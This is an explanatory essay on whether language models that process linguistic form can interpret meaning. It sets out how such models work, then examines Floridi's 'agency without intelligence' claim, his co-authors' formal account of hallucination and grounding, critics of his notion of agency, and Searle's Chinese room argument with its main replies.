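# Can a Language Model That Processes Form Interpret Meaning? Floridi's Claim and the Debate over Understanding

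## What does a language model do with text?

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built around one. Given some text, the model returns a probability for every piece that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write, a program picks a candidate at random in proportion to these probabilities (usually adjusted to favour likelier candidates), adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The program answers a question or summarises an interview by repeating this one step a few hundred or a few thousand times.

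People disagree sharply about whether such a procedure has anything to do with meaning. The philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote in 2023 that language models work statistically on the formal structure of texts, not on their meaning, to do what people do semantically. This is partly a claim about how the models work.

### From words to vectors

Before text reaches the network, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common English words are mostly single tokens, but words in other languages are split more often. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, for example, has 12 words and 27 tokens, three of them for *Trägheit* (inertia). Each token has an index number in a fixed list, and the numbers are only labels. If the developers had swapped the numbers for "wink" and "mortgage" everywhere before training began, the trained model would work in essentially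 the same way.

The network then replaces each index number with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them. If each vector is treated as a point in space, tokens with related uses end up near one another. For example, "sweet" is closer to "honey" and "candy" than to "soup".

A token's vector from this list is the same wherever the token appears, which is a problem because "bank" means something different beside "pond" than beside "loan". Earlier models had only these static vectors. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) lists this among their main shortcomings, along with their insensitivity to word order.

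Present models get round it with a mechanism called attention. Layer by layer, the network recomputes the vector at each position as a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the earlier ones. In the simplified version that Jurafsky and Martin use for teaching, the new vector at position $i$ is

$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the old vector at position $j$ and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share it contributes. To get the shares, the network scores each earlier vector for its similarity to the current one (it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results) and then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Suppose that "pond" scores 2 against "bank", "trees" scores 1 and "noticed" scores 0, and forget the other words. The weights come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the new vector for "bank" takes in a good deal of "pond". A real model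 adds complications. It learns separate transformations of each vector for the comparing and for the summing, it runs several such comparisons side by side, and it passes every result through a further small network before the next layer begins. Stacks of 12 to 96 layers are common.

Models of this type work from left to right, so a vector can draw only on the text up to its position. Jurafsky and Martin compare "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with the same sentence ending in "too wide". A reader takes "it" to be the chicken in the first and the road in the second. But the two sentences are identical up to "it", so the vector at "it" is the same in both and contains information about both the chicken and the road. The vectors can differ only from "tired" or "wide" onwards. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to compute a score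 for every token in its list, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Learning by prediction

All of this depends on the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, which are set by training. The developers take a very large body of text, have the network predict each token from the ones before it, and adjust the weights according to how wrong the predictions were. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the token that comes next.

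Take the sentence "She winked at her friend". The network receives "She winked at her" and gives "friend" a probability of 0.20. The remaining 0.80 is spread over "brother", "reflection" and every other token in the list. The measure of error, which engineers call the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token:

$$-\ln 0.20 = 1.61$$

Complete confidence in "friend" would have brought a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.01 a loss of 4.61. An algorithm called gradient descent now works out, for every weight in the network, which way to nudge it so that the loss falls. After the update the network gives "friend" a probability of 0.30, and the loss is $-\ln 0.30 = 1.20$. (The jump is exaggerated. One update on one sentence would normally move the figure far less.)

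Jurafsky and Martin point out that the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. How the network divided the other 0.80 makes no difference, so at this position "brother" and "carburettor" are equally wrong. If the trained model gives a higher probability to "brother" than to "carburettor" after "She winked at her", that is because other sentences in the training text had "brother" in similar places and hardly any had "carburettor". Training uses an enormous number of sentences. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

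The training process received only which tokens occurred, in what order, and alongside which others. It did not receive the wink or the friend, or the reason for the wink unless somebody wrote it down nearby. But most people who write about winks know what winks are for, and they mention secrets, jokes, flirting and card games far more often than chance would produce. Training can pick up these regularities. Jurafsky and Martin list cases where good prediction needs something that looks like knowledge, such as ending a sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies with "flowers", or completing "The square root of 4 is". Their list also includes "The professor said that" followed by "he", which reflects a habit of writers rather than a fact about professors, but the training procedure treats all of these cases alike.

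After a current model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on sample instructions with good answers, on human ratings of alternative answers, and on problems in areas such as mathematics where a program can check the result. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the international scientific report of that name, capability improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training. Many models also take in images and use tools such as search engines, which may connect them to the world in ways that text alone does not.

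### Form, meaning and the company words keep

Tokens, their order and the patterns in which they occur belong to what linguists call form. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of a speaker's mouth. Meaning is what a text says, what it refers to, or what people use it to do, and theories differ on which of these is basic. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between an expression and the intention a speaker uses it to convey, and that intention lies outside language. Someone who thinks a word's meaning consists largely in its relations to other words will draw the line between form and meaning elsewhere, and will more readily find meaning in a system that has learned those relations. Much of the debate about language models is a disagreement over how to define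 meaning, even when the parties present it as a disagreement about machines.

The distributional hypothesis, which goes back to linguists of the 1950s, links form to meaning by holding that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. J. R. Firth's version is widely quoted: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" In *Distributional Semantics*, Boleda (2026) gives the example of "cat" and "dog", which both fit the gap in "I just took my __ to the vet". Boleda describes the link as causal, with similar meanings producing similar surroundings. Because a computer can count a word's surroundings but not its meaning, researchers work backwards from the surroundings to estimate the meaning.

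Inferring similar meanings from similar contexts can go wrong. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a reader who has never met the word "difficult" but finds it where "hard" occurs, before "decision" and in talk of steep hills, and concludes that the two words mean much the same. But "easy" can also come before "decision", so the reader needs the sentences about steep hills, and many others, to tell "difficult" from "easy". With enough text, the method works well. In one set of vectors that Boleda shows, "mayonnaise", "ketchup" and "mustard" lie closer to each other than to "jam" or "syrup". Such distances also reproduce people's judgements, for instance that "cord" is like "string" and unlike "smile". Boleda regards language models as a generalisation of the same approach, with the initial token vectors serving as a sort of lexicon.

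How much this proves depends on how strongly one states the hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin say that *some aspects* of meaning can come from text alone, and the ketchup example is enough to support that. A much stronger version is that the surrounding text is enough to determine what a word means. Distances between vectors don't establish this. The vectors for "mustard" and "ketchup" are close together, but that leaves open whether they also determine which stuff in the fridge "mustard" refers to.

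In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, the philosopher Christoph Durt uses "co-text" for the text that surrounds a word and "context" for both the co-text and the situation: who is speaking, to whom, for what purpose, and against what shared background. The same sentence, "This is a very insightful paper", may be praise or a sneer depending on the situation. Engineers, however, use "context" for the text that a model receives, so when they say a model "takes account of context", they mean, in Durt's terms, that it takes account of co-text.

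The boundary between context and co-text is not fixed, since people can describe a situation in words. If "Anna had been cheating at cards all evening" comes before the sentence about the wink, a piece of context has become co-text, which the model can use. Durt accepts this, though he thinks no description could capture the whole of a situation. He also points out that people wrote the training text in real situations, so its patterns are connected to those situations. For him, the right question is how far processing co-text can make up for missing context, and he thinks it can do so to a remarkable extent. Durt also concludes that language models do not understand language. This conclusion depends on the extra premise that understanding requires access to the wider context, and one can use his two terms without accepting that premise.

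### Three things an interpretation can be

Suppose a researcher gives a model notes on a card game in which Anna winks at her partner just before he bids, and asks what the wink meant. The model returns "Anna was letting her partner know that she held strong cards." The phrase "meaningful interpretation" is ambiguous, and whether this output counts as one may depend on which sense is used.

It may just mean a text that readers find meaningful, such as the sentence about Anna. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on language models, Durt and Krämer argue that a system can produce such text without any understanding, because different means can lead to the same end. But they don't think "parroting" explains how it does so, because repetition alone would not yield sensible replies to so many different requests.

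In a more demanding sense, an interpretation is a text that gets the meaning right. If Anna had dust in her eye, or was winking to mislead the other side, the sentence is just as readable but false. *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026) describes the ordinary work of the humanities in similar terms, as constructing an analysis of what an artefact means in its social or historical setting. One can judge such an analysis without asking who or what wrote it. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) restates an old view from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, that interpreting never consists in extracting a fixed meaning. We can at least ask Anna what she meant by a wink, although she might lie, but for a poem or a ritual, "right" may mean "better supported than the rival readings", which is still a standard that a text can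 fail to meet.

Both of these are interpretations in the sense of a product, a text that states what something means. Interpretation can also be an act, in which someone who understands what winks are works out what this one meant. That person could defend the reading by pointing to what Anna did in the previous hand, or withdraw it when the partner bids low. The hermeneutic tradition mostly has the act in mind. The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, as *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) presents him, treated understanding as an event rooted in language, tradition and dialogue, and fluent text is not yet such an event. Writers easily switch between the two senses. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs* calls interpretation a productive act and then, following work in the digital humanities, also counts the vector models that software builds from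 texts as interpretations.

The product of interpretation can be right or wrong whether or not an act of interpretation produced it. A friend who has known Anna for years may think hard about the wink and get it wrong, while a fortune cookie may get it right by luck, without anyone having worked it out. We can find out whether the sentence about the strong cards is meaningful to readers by asking some of them, and whether it is correct by learning more about Anna and the game. Neither inquiry would show whether the model grasped what it was writing about. That requires evidence about the model itself, or an argument about what a system of its kind could grasp.

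## What does Floridi claim, and how does he argue for it?

In a 2023 editorial about ChatGPT, Floridi claims that language models do "statistically" what people do "semantically", by "working on the formal structure, and not on the meaning" of texts. He bases his argument on the kind of system a language model is. He also writes, without much elaboration, that these models do not think, reason or understand.

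### Success without understanding

Most of the editorial concerns what follows if this is true and the models succeed anyway. Floridi had ChatGPT summarise the *Divine Comedy* and judged the result better than a mediocre student's. It used to be fairly safe to assume that whoever wrote a decent summary had understood at least some of the book. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the announcement of one of his lectures, states the more general assumption that acting intelligently requires being intelligent. Floridi thinks AI has refuted it. He wrote in the editorial that we have "decoupled the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent". He calls the result *agere sine intelligere*, acting without understanding.

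Floridi calls this a new form of agency. A sea wave also changes things, but it cannot learn to change them differently, whereas ChatGPT's developers had improved its answers by training it on feedback. Until now, he says, the only things people believed acted and learned in this way were natural (animals) or supernatural (gods and spirits).

Floridi offers less support for the claim that the models understand nothing. He mostly points to failures, such as invented references, plain factual mistakes and a confused answer to a simple question about family relations. But he also compares these errors to security holes, which engineers patch once someone finds them. If the errors are evidence against understanding, the patches should be some evidence for it. The failures work better as illustrations of a conclusion he draws from how the models work.

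Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, meaning that they put words together by probability without any understanding. Floridi found the label only partly apt. Parrots have a good deal of intelligence of their own, he objected, and language models do more than repeat, since they restructure their training material into new texts. He preferred to compare them to a lazy student who takes a little from each of a dozen set readings and hands in something coherent without having understood much. (This is an odd choice for his purpose, because even a lazy student understands most of the sentences in the readings.)

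Floridi had argued for years that very different processes can produce the same result. In a 2020 article on GPT-3, he and Massimo Chiriatti pointed out that nobody can tell from a mown lawn whether a person or a robot mowed it. In a 2025 interview with Public Seminar, he used the example of clean dishes, where a visitor cannot tell whether Floridi or his dishwasher washed them. He says we can learn nothing about the process from the outcome. This is a good reason not to infer either understanding or a lack of it from fluent text, so Floridi's negative claim has to rest on what he knows about the process.

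Floridi's view of the process follows the philosopher John Searle, who held that computers handle symbols by their form and that this does not amount to grasping what the symbols mean. Floridi told the interviewers that Searle was "absolutely right" and that the criticism still stands. He asked them to imagine a million-piece jigsaw on a transparent screen, with a person on one side and a machine on the other. The person sees Raphael's *School of Athens* emerge and assumes whoever is placing the pieces can see it too. On the machine's side every piece is white, and the machine fits them together by shape.

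The jigsaw analogy makes linguistic form look less informative about meaning than it is. In a jigsaw, the shapes of the pieces have nothing to do with the picture, so a solver working from the blank side would learn nothing about the philosophers on the front. But people choose words for what they mean, which is why counting which words occur together can place "mustard" near "ketchup". A machine that fits words together by their patterns of use therefore has information that the jigsaw solver lacks. The analogy doesn't help settle whether using that information amounts to any grasp of meaning.

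Floridi also sets a rather high standard for meaning in the interview. He grants dolphins, dogs and birds some semantics, meaning that they have signals that mean something, but he reserves for people the ability to make sense of the world through language, for instance to see a place as a jungle and not as a forest or a garden. Denying a language model this ability is much easier than denying it the use of meaningful signals. Floridi denies it both, because he regards everything it does as syntactic and statistical.

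Also in 2025, Floridi named the new kind of agency "artificial agency". *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) summarises his proposal that it differs from the purposefulness of living things, the determinism of mechanisms and human intention.

### Two routes from a question to an answer

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé present the most careful version of the argument in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (December 2025). They compare two ways a person with a question can arrive at claims about the world. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things through the arrows between them, but readers can follow most of the argument using only sets.

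Both routes begin with a person's situation, $h$, which includes what she knows already and what she wants to find out. On the human route she consults texts and interprets them:

$$H \xrightarrow{\text{consult}} C \xrightarrow{\text{interpret}} \mathrm{Pred}(W)$$

Here $H$ is the set of such situations, $C$ is the stock of human-written texts, and $\mathrm{Pred}(W)$ is the set of propositions about the world. The paper models a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. For a given situation $h$, this route leads to a set of propositions, $P_{\text{human}}(h)$.

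The other route runs through a language model:

$$H \xrightarrow{\text{prompt}} C' \xrightarrow{\text{add model}} G\times C' \xrightarrow{\text{run}} O \xrightarrow{\text{interpret}} \mathrm{Pred}(W)$$

The person turns her question into a tokenised prompt ($C'$). The second arrow pairs the prompt with one trained model from the set $G$. The model produces an output in $O$, which is only a string, and a reader interprets it as a claim. This gives the set $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$. Every arrow except the second can lead to several results, because a person can phrase a question in many ways, the model picks its words partly at random, and readers can interpret a sentence in more than one way.

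The authors call the model's route sound for a situation $h$ if

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h)\subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

The model's answer may contain only what the person could have got from the texts. They call anything extra a hallucination. In their example, Alice asks for the primary inputs of photosynthesis, and the human route gives light, carbon dioxide and water. If the model answers "light and carbon dioxide", the answer passes even though it leaves out water, because both items are in the human set. If it answers "light, carbon dioxide and soil", it fails because soil is not in the set.

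The first answer passes only if the reader takes it as two separate claims, that light is an input and that carbon dioxide is one. Alice asked for *the* primary inputs, and most people would take "light and carbon dioxide" as the complete list, which it isn't. So whether the answer passes depends a good deal on the last arrow, where someone decides what the output means.

A refusal to answer adds no propositions, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so a refusal is always sound. The authors regard this as a strength of their framework because it rewards a model for admitting ignorance. But it also means that a model that refused every question would be perfectly sound. The authors hold that hallucination is built into language models and cannot be eradicated. That may be true of any model worth using, but it does not follow from the definition.

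Soundness also differs from truth. The authors discuss a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna that gave correct help when someone asked about Python code. They count this as a failure because the relevant texts were the company's own documents, which contained nothing about Python. Conversely, a model can pass by repeating a mistake in the relevant texts. The authors use "hallucination" to mean a claim without warrant, whether or not it is true.

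The framework also gives a precise account of what goes wrong when a prompt leaves out the situation. Two people in different situations may type the same words, $c'$, and the model receives only the words. To be sound whoever is asking, it may assert only what holds in all the situations that could have produced the prompt:

$$\bigcap_{h:\,p(h)=c'}P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

where $p$ is the prompting step. Suppose that one researcher is watching a card game and another a wedding, and both ask "What does a wink mean here?" For the card game, the human set might be {the wink was deliberate, it was a signal to a partner}. For the wedding it might be {the wink was deliberate, it was a friendly joke}. Only "the wink was deliberate" is in both. That answer is safe and nearly useless, and the remedy is to put more of the situation into words, as Durt's distinction between context and co-text would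 suggest.

### Meaning on loan

The authors' main thesis is that language models bypass the symbol grounding problem without solving it. The problem, posed by Stevan Harnad, is how symbols that a system handles by rule could be connected to the things they stand for. Language models bypass it by working with texts whose words people have already connected to the world.

According to Floridi and colleagues, people make this connection in several ways at once. Someone who writes that snow is white has usually seen snow and felt how cold it is. A causal chain runs from snow to her brain to the sentence. She has also made a claim that others can ask her to justify. None of this happens when a model trains on the sentence. In their view, the model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" in certain settings, but not that Paris is the capital of France.

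This explains why the models are so useful. Since people use words systematically to talk about a shared world, the patterns in their texts mirror some of the structure of that world, and a model that picks up the patterns inherits the structure. "But inheritance is not possession", as the authors put it. Where the patterns run out or mislead, the model has no other access to Paris with which to check what it has written. They extend the argument to models that take in images, on the grounds that a picture is one more representation. (They also adopt the parrot label that Floridi had found wanting in 2023, and describe the training data as the parrot's feed.)

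The authors allow that a model's output may be called grounded, as long as one adds that the model did not do the grounding. If that is right, the sentence "Anna was letting her partner know that she held strong cards" can be about Anna and about cards in the ordinary way, and a reader can check it against the game. Borrowed meaning may therefore be enough for interpretation as a product. The thesis counts only against interpretation as an act, which requires somebody to grasp the meaning.

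Even there the line is hard to draw, because most people who know that Paris is the capital of France learned it from other people's words, and the authors accept reading and testimony as ways of being connected to Paris. They would presumably answer that a human reader also has other experience to draw on. But then the model is disqualified because it has only texts, and explaining why that should matter so much requires a theory of meaning.

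### Is the conclusion built into the diagram?

In the authors' diagram, an arrow $x$ from the human situation $H$ to the world $W$ stands for experience, such as seeing the snow. They point out that the model's route never includes this arrow, and say the diagram therefore shows formally that the model cannot reach past language to the world.

But the human route does not include it either. That route goes from the situation to the texts to the propositions, so $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is what a person could find out without leaving a library. The diagram also has no arrow for writing, which is how experience would get into the texts in the first place. The authors say in a footnote that the role of $x$ is mainly conceptual. (It does enter their result on when an answer amounts to knowledge, but the experience in question is the user's.)

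Suppose someone thinks that a causal chain running through the people who wrote the training data is enough to connect a model to Paris, and so adds an arrow from $G$ to $W$. Every set $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ and $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ would stay the same, and so would the verdict on every answer. Deleting $x$ would change nothing either. The soundness condition is therefore compatible with models having grounding or lacking it. The authors assume that models lack grounding when they draw the diagram, and then read that conclusion off it. They could hardly have derived it, since they chose to describe people and models at a level that leaves out how either works inside.

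This premise may be true, and the authors give reasons for it in their prose. The case for it depends on those reasons, which the mathematics doesn't strengthen.

Much the same goes for the last arrow on the model's route, the step from output to propositions. Floridi and colleagues assign this step to the human user, who gives meaning to the string the model produces. One of their reasons is that "Paris" is a string of five letters until someone takes it as a claim about a capital. That is true, but it is equally true of "Paris" in an encyclopaedia. The human route also includes a reader who interprets a text, and nobody concludes from this that the encyclopaedist meant nothing. The need for a reader therefore cannot distinguish the model from the encyclopaedist.

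Their better argument follows the philosopher Robert Brandom. They hold that to mean something by a sentence, a speaker must be able to give reasons for it, take on commitments and answer for them. Training changes a model's weights when people dislike its output, but the model cannot consider the correction as a reason and accept or reject it. Alice, who uses the model's answer, is accountable for it. Anyone who accepts this account of meaning will agree that the model's string means nothing to the model itself. Others start from a different account, and the replies to them are discussed with the rival theories of meaning.

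The authors also appeal to Ockham's razor, arguing that if pattern-matching explains the behaviour, there is no need to add understanding. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) answer arguments of this sort by pointing out that a person, at the level of neurons, could also be described as a collection of dumb stochastic processes. A system's properties depend on how such processes are organised, so a description of the parts does not reveal them. This does not show that language models understand anything, but it does show that "statistically" and "semantically" need not exclude each other. Floridi's original sentence gets much of its force from suggesting that they do.

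### Does a new theorem count as a hallucination?

The human benchmark raises a separate problem when a model discovers something new. Suppose a mathematician asks whether a conjecture $T$ is true, and the model replies with the first correct proof of it.

Take the benchmark first as what people have concluded so far. The texts report that $T$ is an open question, so

$$P_{\text{human}}(h)=\{T\text{ is open}\},\qquad P_{\text{AI}}(h)=\{T\}$$

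The inclusion fails, so the proved theorem is a hallucination. A month later, mathematicians have checked the proof and written about it. $T$ is now in the human set, so the same output is sound, even though neither the model nor the theorem has changed.

The paper's own, more generous benchmark is what a suitably idealised human could draw from consulting and interpreting reliable texts. Whether this includes the new theorem $T$ depends on the idealisation. If the ideal human can work out everything that follows from accepted mathematics, then $T$ is included and the model passes. But so is every other provable theorem, including those that no actual person would ever reach, so the benchmark has little to do with human ability. If she is only extremely well read, and interpreting a text means finding the claims it could plausibly be making, then $T$ is excluded because no text makes that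 claim, and it again counts as a hallucination.

The second reading is closer to the authors' definition of the interpreting step, but it conflicts with their footnote defining hallucination. There they allow a claim to go beyond the input if the norms of the task can justify it. Mathematical proofs go beyond the input in this way. The obvious fix is to let the ideal human follow and check a proof she is given, but then the model's output becomes one of the texts she consults.

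Floridi and colleagues say that their results do not depend on how the benchmark is set. This seems right for the thesis about grounding, because the symbols in the new proof could get their meaning entirely from mathematicians even though no mathematician had reached the result. But the choice of benchmark determines which outputs count as hallucinations. The theorem also fits poorly with their description of language models as interfaces to what people have already written, because a model can use meanings borrowed from people to reach a conclusion that nobody had written down.

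Interpreting behaviour raises a different difficulty. From the notes on Anna's card game, a competent reader could conclude that she was signalling to her partner or misleading the other side. The authors allow the human set to contain contradictory readings, so a model that gives either one is sound, meaning that a sensible person might offer that reading. They also define a stricter kind of agreement, in which both routes single out the same possible world. If the human reader cannot decide between a signal and a bluff, there is no single world to agree on.

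### Proposing explanations and testing them

If an answer can be sensible and still wrong, somebody has to check it. Who does the checking is a central concern of a companion paper, *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025), also from December 2025. The paper looks at answers that resemble abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a possible cause. For example, someone who comes home to a wet lawn might suppose that it has rained. Inference to the best explanation also compares possible causes. Footprints by the window and a missing laptop could mean a burglary, or that a friend borrowed the laptop and left by the window. A broken lock would favour the burglary.

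A language model asked why a car might not start on a cold morning might mention a weak battery and thickened oil, then finish with "Based on your description, the battery is the most likely explanation", even though the asker had described nothing except the cold. The authors explain the last sentence as a conversational move. People who list possible causes often end by picking one, and the model has learned this pattern along with the facts about batteries. On their account, the whole answer comes from learned association, and it looks like an inference because the people who wrote the training texts were making inferences.

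They put the missing part in terms of Bayes' rule, which says how probable a hypothesis is once the evidence is in:

$$P(\text{hypothesis}\mid\text{evidence})\;\propto\;P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{hypothesis})\times P(\text{hypothesis})$$

The last factor is how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. According to the authors, a language model in effect draws explanations that are plausible beforehand, but it gets no evidence from the actual car to correct them. It can also offer an explanation when a careful person would say she needed to know more.

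They conclude that models may propose hypotheses and people must test them. In a 2023 study they cite, assistants built on GPT models suggested several ways a crime might have happened, and investigators thought some of them novel and worth following up, even if they turned out to be wrong. The authors recommend treating such suggestions like those of an anonymous poster on an internet forum. A researcher could treat a model's readings of Anna's wink the same way and check them against what Anna was holding and what she did in the other hands.

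This is sensible advice, but as an argument that the models do not reason, it confuses being unable to check an explanation with not having inferred one. A mechanic who hears about a car over the telephone cannot check the battery, but she can still infer that it is probably flat. An argument against the model would have to rest on how it arrives at its answer, and the authors' own examples make that difficult. They say that a Bayesian network, a program that computes the most probable cause of a patient's symptoms, effectively performs inference to the best explanation, so by their account a statistical process can do it.

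Their remaining reason is that a language model's probabilities are about tokens, not hypotheses. This is true of the model's output. But if the network represents a flat battery and weighs that explanation against thick oil before producing the next token, then "it predicts tokens" would be accurate but leave out the interesting part. The authors mention researchers who think something like this happens, but they themselves prefer to call it statistical inference. Whether it happens is a question that experiments on the insides of models, rather than definitions, can help to settle.

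They respond to the objection that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests. They say the models may have been trained on many similar problems and can still fail when a problem is changed slightly. This reply relies on how models performed up to 2025, so newer results could weaken it. They also point out that models that write out hidden reasoning before answering still produce one token after another. That seems a weak reply, because people who think aloud also produce one word after another.

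### Agents without intelligence, or the reverse?

Some of Floridi's critics object more to the phrase "agency without intelligence" than to what he says about meaning. His notion of an agent comes from his 2004 work with J. W. Sanders. According to *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), an agent in their sense interacts with its environment, operates without direct outside control and adapts based on past interactions, but doesn't need goals.

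van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, rejects both halves of the phrase. She quotes Floridi and Sanders's broadest definition, by which an agent is whatever starts a change in its surroundings, and their own remark that this makes no difference between a person called Jan and an earthquake. If so, she argues, "agent" says no more than "cause", and the adjective in front of it has to do all the work. She would keep the word for systems that things can be "up to", as it is up to an animal when it eats and which way it goes to find food.

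The earthquake example is a fair objection to the broad definition, but Floridi can answer it with his condition about adapting. An earthquake learns nothing, and he used a sea wave to make the same distinction in 2023. It is less clear how well language models meet the condition. They change a great deal during training, but Barandiaran and Almendros point out that running a trained model does not change it. Engineers can add an external memory, which makes the whole system more adaptable than the model inside it.

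van Lier's objection to "without intelligence" is that a model does not produce meaningful text alone. A user has to choose a good prompt, judge the result and ask for changes, and she needs understanding for all of this. The agent that writes the text is therefore the user and the model together, and that agent is not free of intelligence. van Lier accepts that the model on its own can generate text without understanding, so she leaves Floridi's claim about the model standing. Her point also weakens as people give models longer tasks with less supervision. But it fits remarkably well with what Floridi himself wrote two years later. If a human reader has to supply the meaning, as he and his co-authors maintain, then every successful answer includes a contribution from someone who understands, and the success does not belong to the model alone.

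Barandiaran and Almendros set a stricter standard for agents, drawn from theories that tie the mind to the living body. An agent must produce and maintain itself, have norms that arise from its own need to survive, and initiate its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, sugar is good for it and poison is bad, and it steers itself. ChatGPT fails the first two because people build it, maintain it and set its training target. It meets the third only partly at best because it waits for a prompt, although software that lets it plan and use tools brings it somewhat closer. These conditions nearly rule out any artefact by definition, and someone who finds Floridi's looser sense of "agent" useful can reject them.

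Barandiaran and Almendros also object that Floridi has things the wrong way round, and they reverse his phrase to propose "(collective) intelligence without agency". They see a language model as a library that talks. The intelligence in its answers belongs to the many people whose writing went into it, and calling the model unintelligent overlooks those people. Floridi could accept most of this, since he also attributes the model's success to the people who wrote the texts. Barandiaran and Almendros think the model does much more than recombine words by probability, but they also say it has no intentions of its own and no concern for whether it reaches a goal. This puts them closer to Floridi than their reversal of his phrase suggests.

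## Why might form alone never yield meaning?

Floridi's central premise is that handling symbols by their form does not amount to understanding them. He takes it from a thought experiment about a man in a room. Two later arguments, one about a dictionary and one about an octopus, reach similar conclusions. Writers often cite the three together, although the three differ on what the machine lacks and what could supply it.

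### The man in the room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate it, a program could answer "no", even though this isn't stated in the story, because Schank's group had given it a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

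Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching characters from one batch with characters from another by shape alone. Unknown to him, the batches are a description of restaurants, a story involving a hamburger and some questions, and the characters he passes back are the answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer following the rules would do, but he doesn't understand the story.

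Ten years later Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, put the argument into numbered steps, which come to this:

1. Programs are purely formal. They consist of rules for handling symbols, whatever the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them content.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for having a mind.

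Searle uses the Chinese room to support the third step of his argument, that form alone is not enough for meaning. He also says that this step is, at one level, true by definition, because form and content are different things. But that difference doesn't show that form is insufficient for content. Air pressure and the movement of molecules are different notions too, yet the right movement of molecules is enough for pressure.

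Searle denies only that anything understands *solely* because it runs the right program. He thinks machines can think, because brains are machines, and that even digital computers can, since a brain carries out some program or other. To conclude that ChatGPT understands nothing, one also needs a claim about what else understanding requires. Searle's is that brains produce understanding through their particular causal powers. He points out that a simulated stomach does not digest pizza, and he sees no more reason to expect a simulated brain to understand. But a simulated adding machine does add. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like digesting or more like adding.

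The best-known objection is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a larger system, along with the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, reports that many people find this answer unconvincing because it seems to confuse two systems in the same place. If the man's head now contains a second system that converses in Chinese, his answers in English about what he understands are evidence only about the first. Searle anticipated this objection and wrote that the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", whereas the English one knows that "hamburger" refers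 to hamburgers. But this describes what the man notices about the symbols, and it remains an open question whether the second system has anything more. Searle also complains that his opponents' only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives good answers. That also seems right. The thought experiment establishes that the *man* doesn't understand Chinese, which nobody disputed, but it leaves readers to judge by intuition whether the system does.

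A different objection, the robot reply, is that a computer with a camera and arms could understand. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters now come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and he still doesn't understand the characters for "hamburger." Chalmers explains that Searle is unmoved because the kind of content he has in mind depends only on what goes on inside the head, so a brain kept alive in a vat would have the same thoughts as his. If so, connecting a system to the world can't supply that content. The robot reply will seem much stronger to someone who thinks "hamburger" refers to hamburgers partly because of people's dealings with them.

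### From rule books to trained networks

Schank's group wrote their program's knowledge of restaurants by hand, whereas a language model's weights come from training on text. Does Searle's argument still apply to language models?

In 1980 Searle said that his Chinese room argument covered any simulation of the mind on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and in 1990 he addressed neural networks directly. He argued that a man with a rule book could compute, one step at a time, anything a network computes in parallel. He also imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who speak only English, each acting as a node in the network. The gym gives correct answers in Chinese, but nobody in it knows any Chinese.

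Churchland and Churchland, replying to Searle in the same issue of *Scientific American*, suggested that a big enough gym might have mental features as a whole, as brains have features that single neurons lack. Searle granted the possibility but said it would have nothing to do with computation. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland judged Searle's extension of his argument to networks fallacious. The extension is at least unpersuasive as it stands, since Searle understood English even though none of his neurons did.

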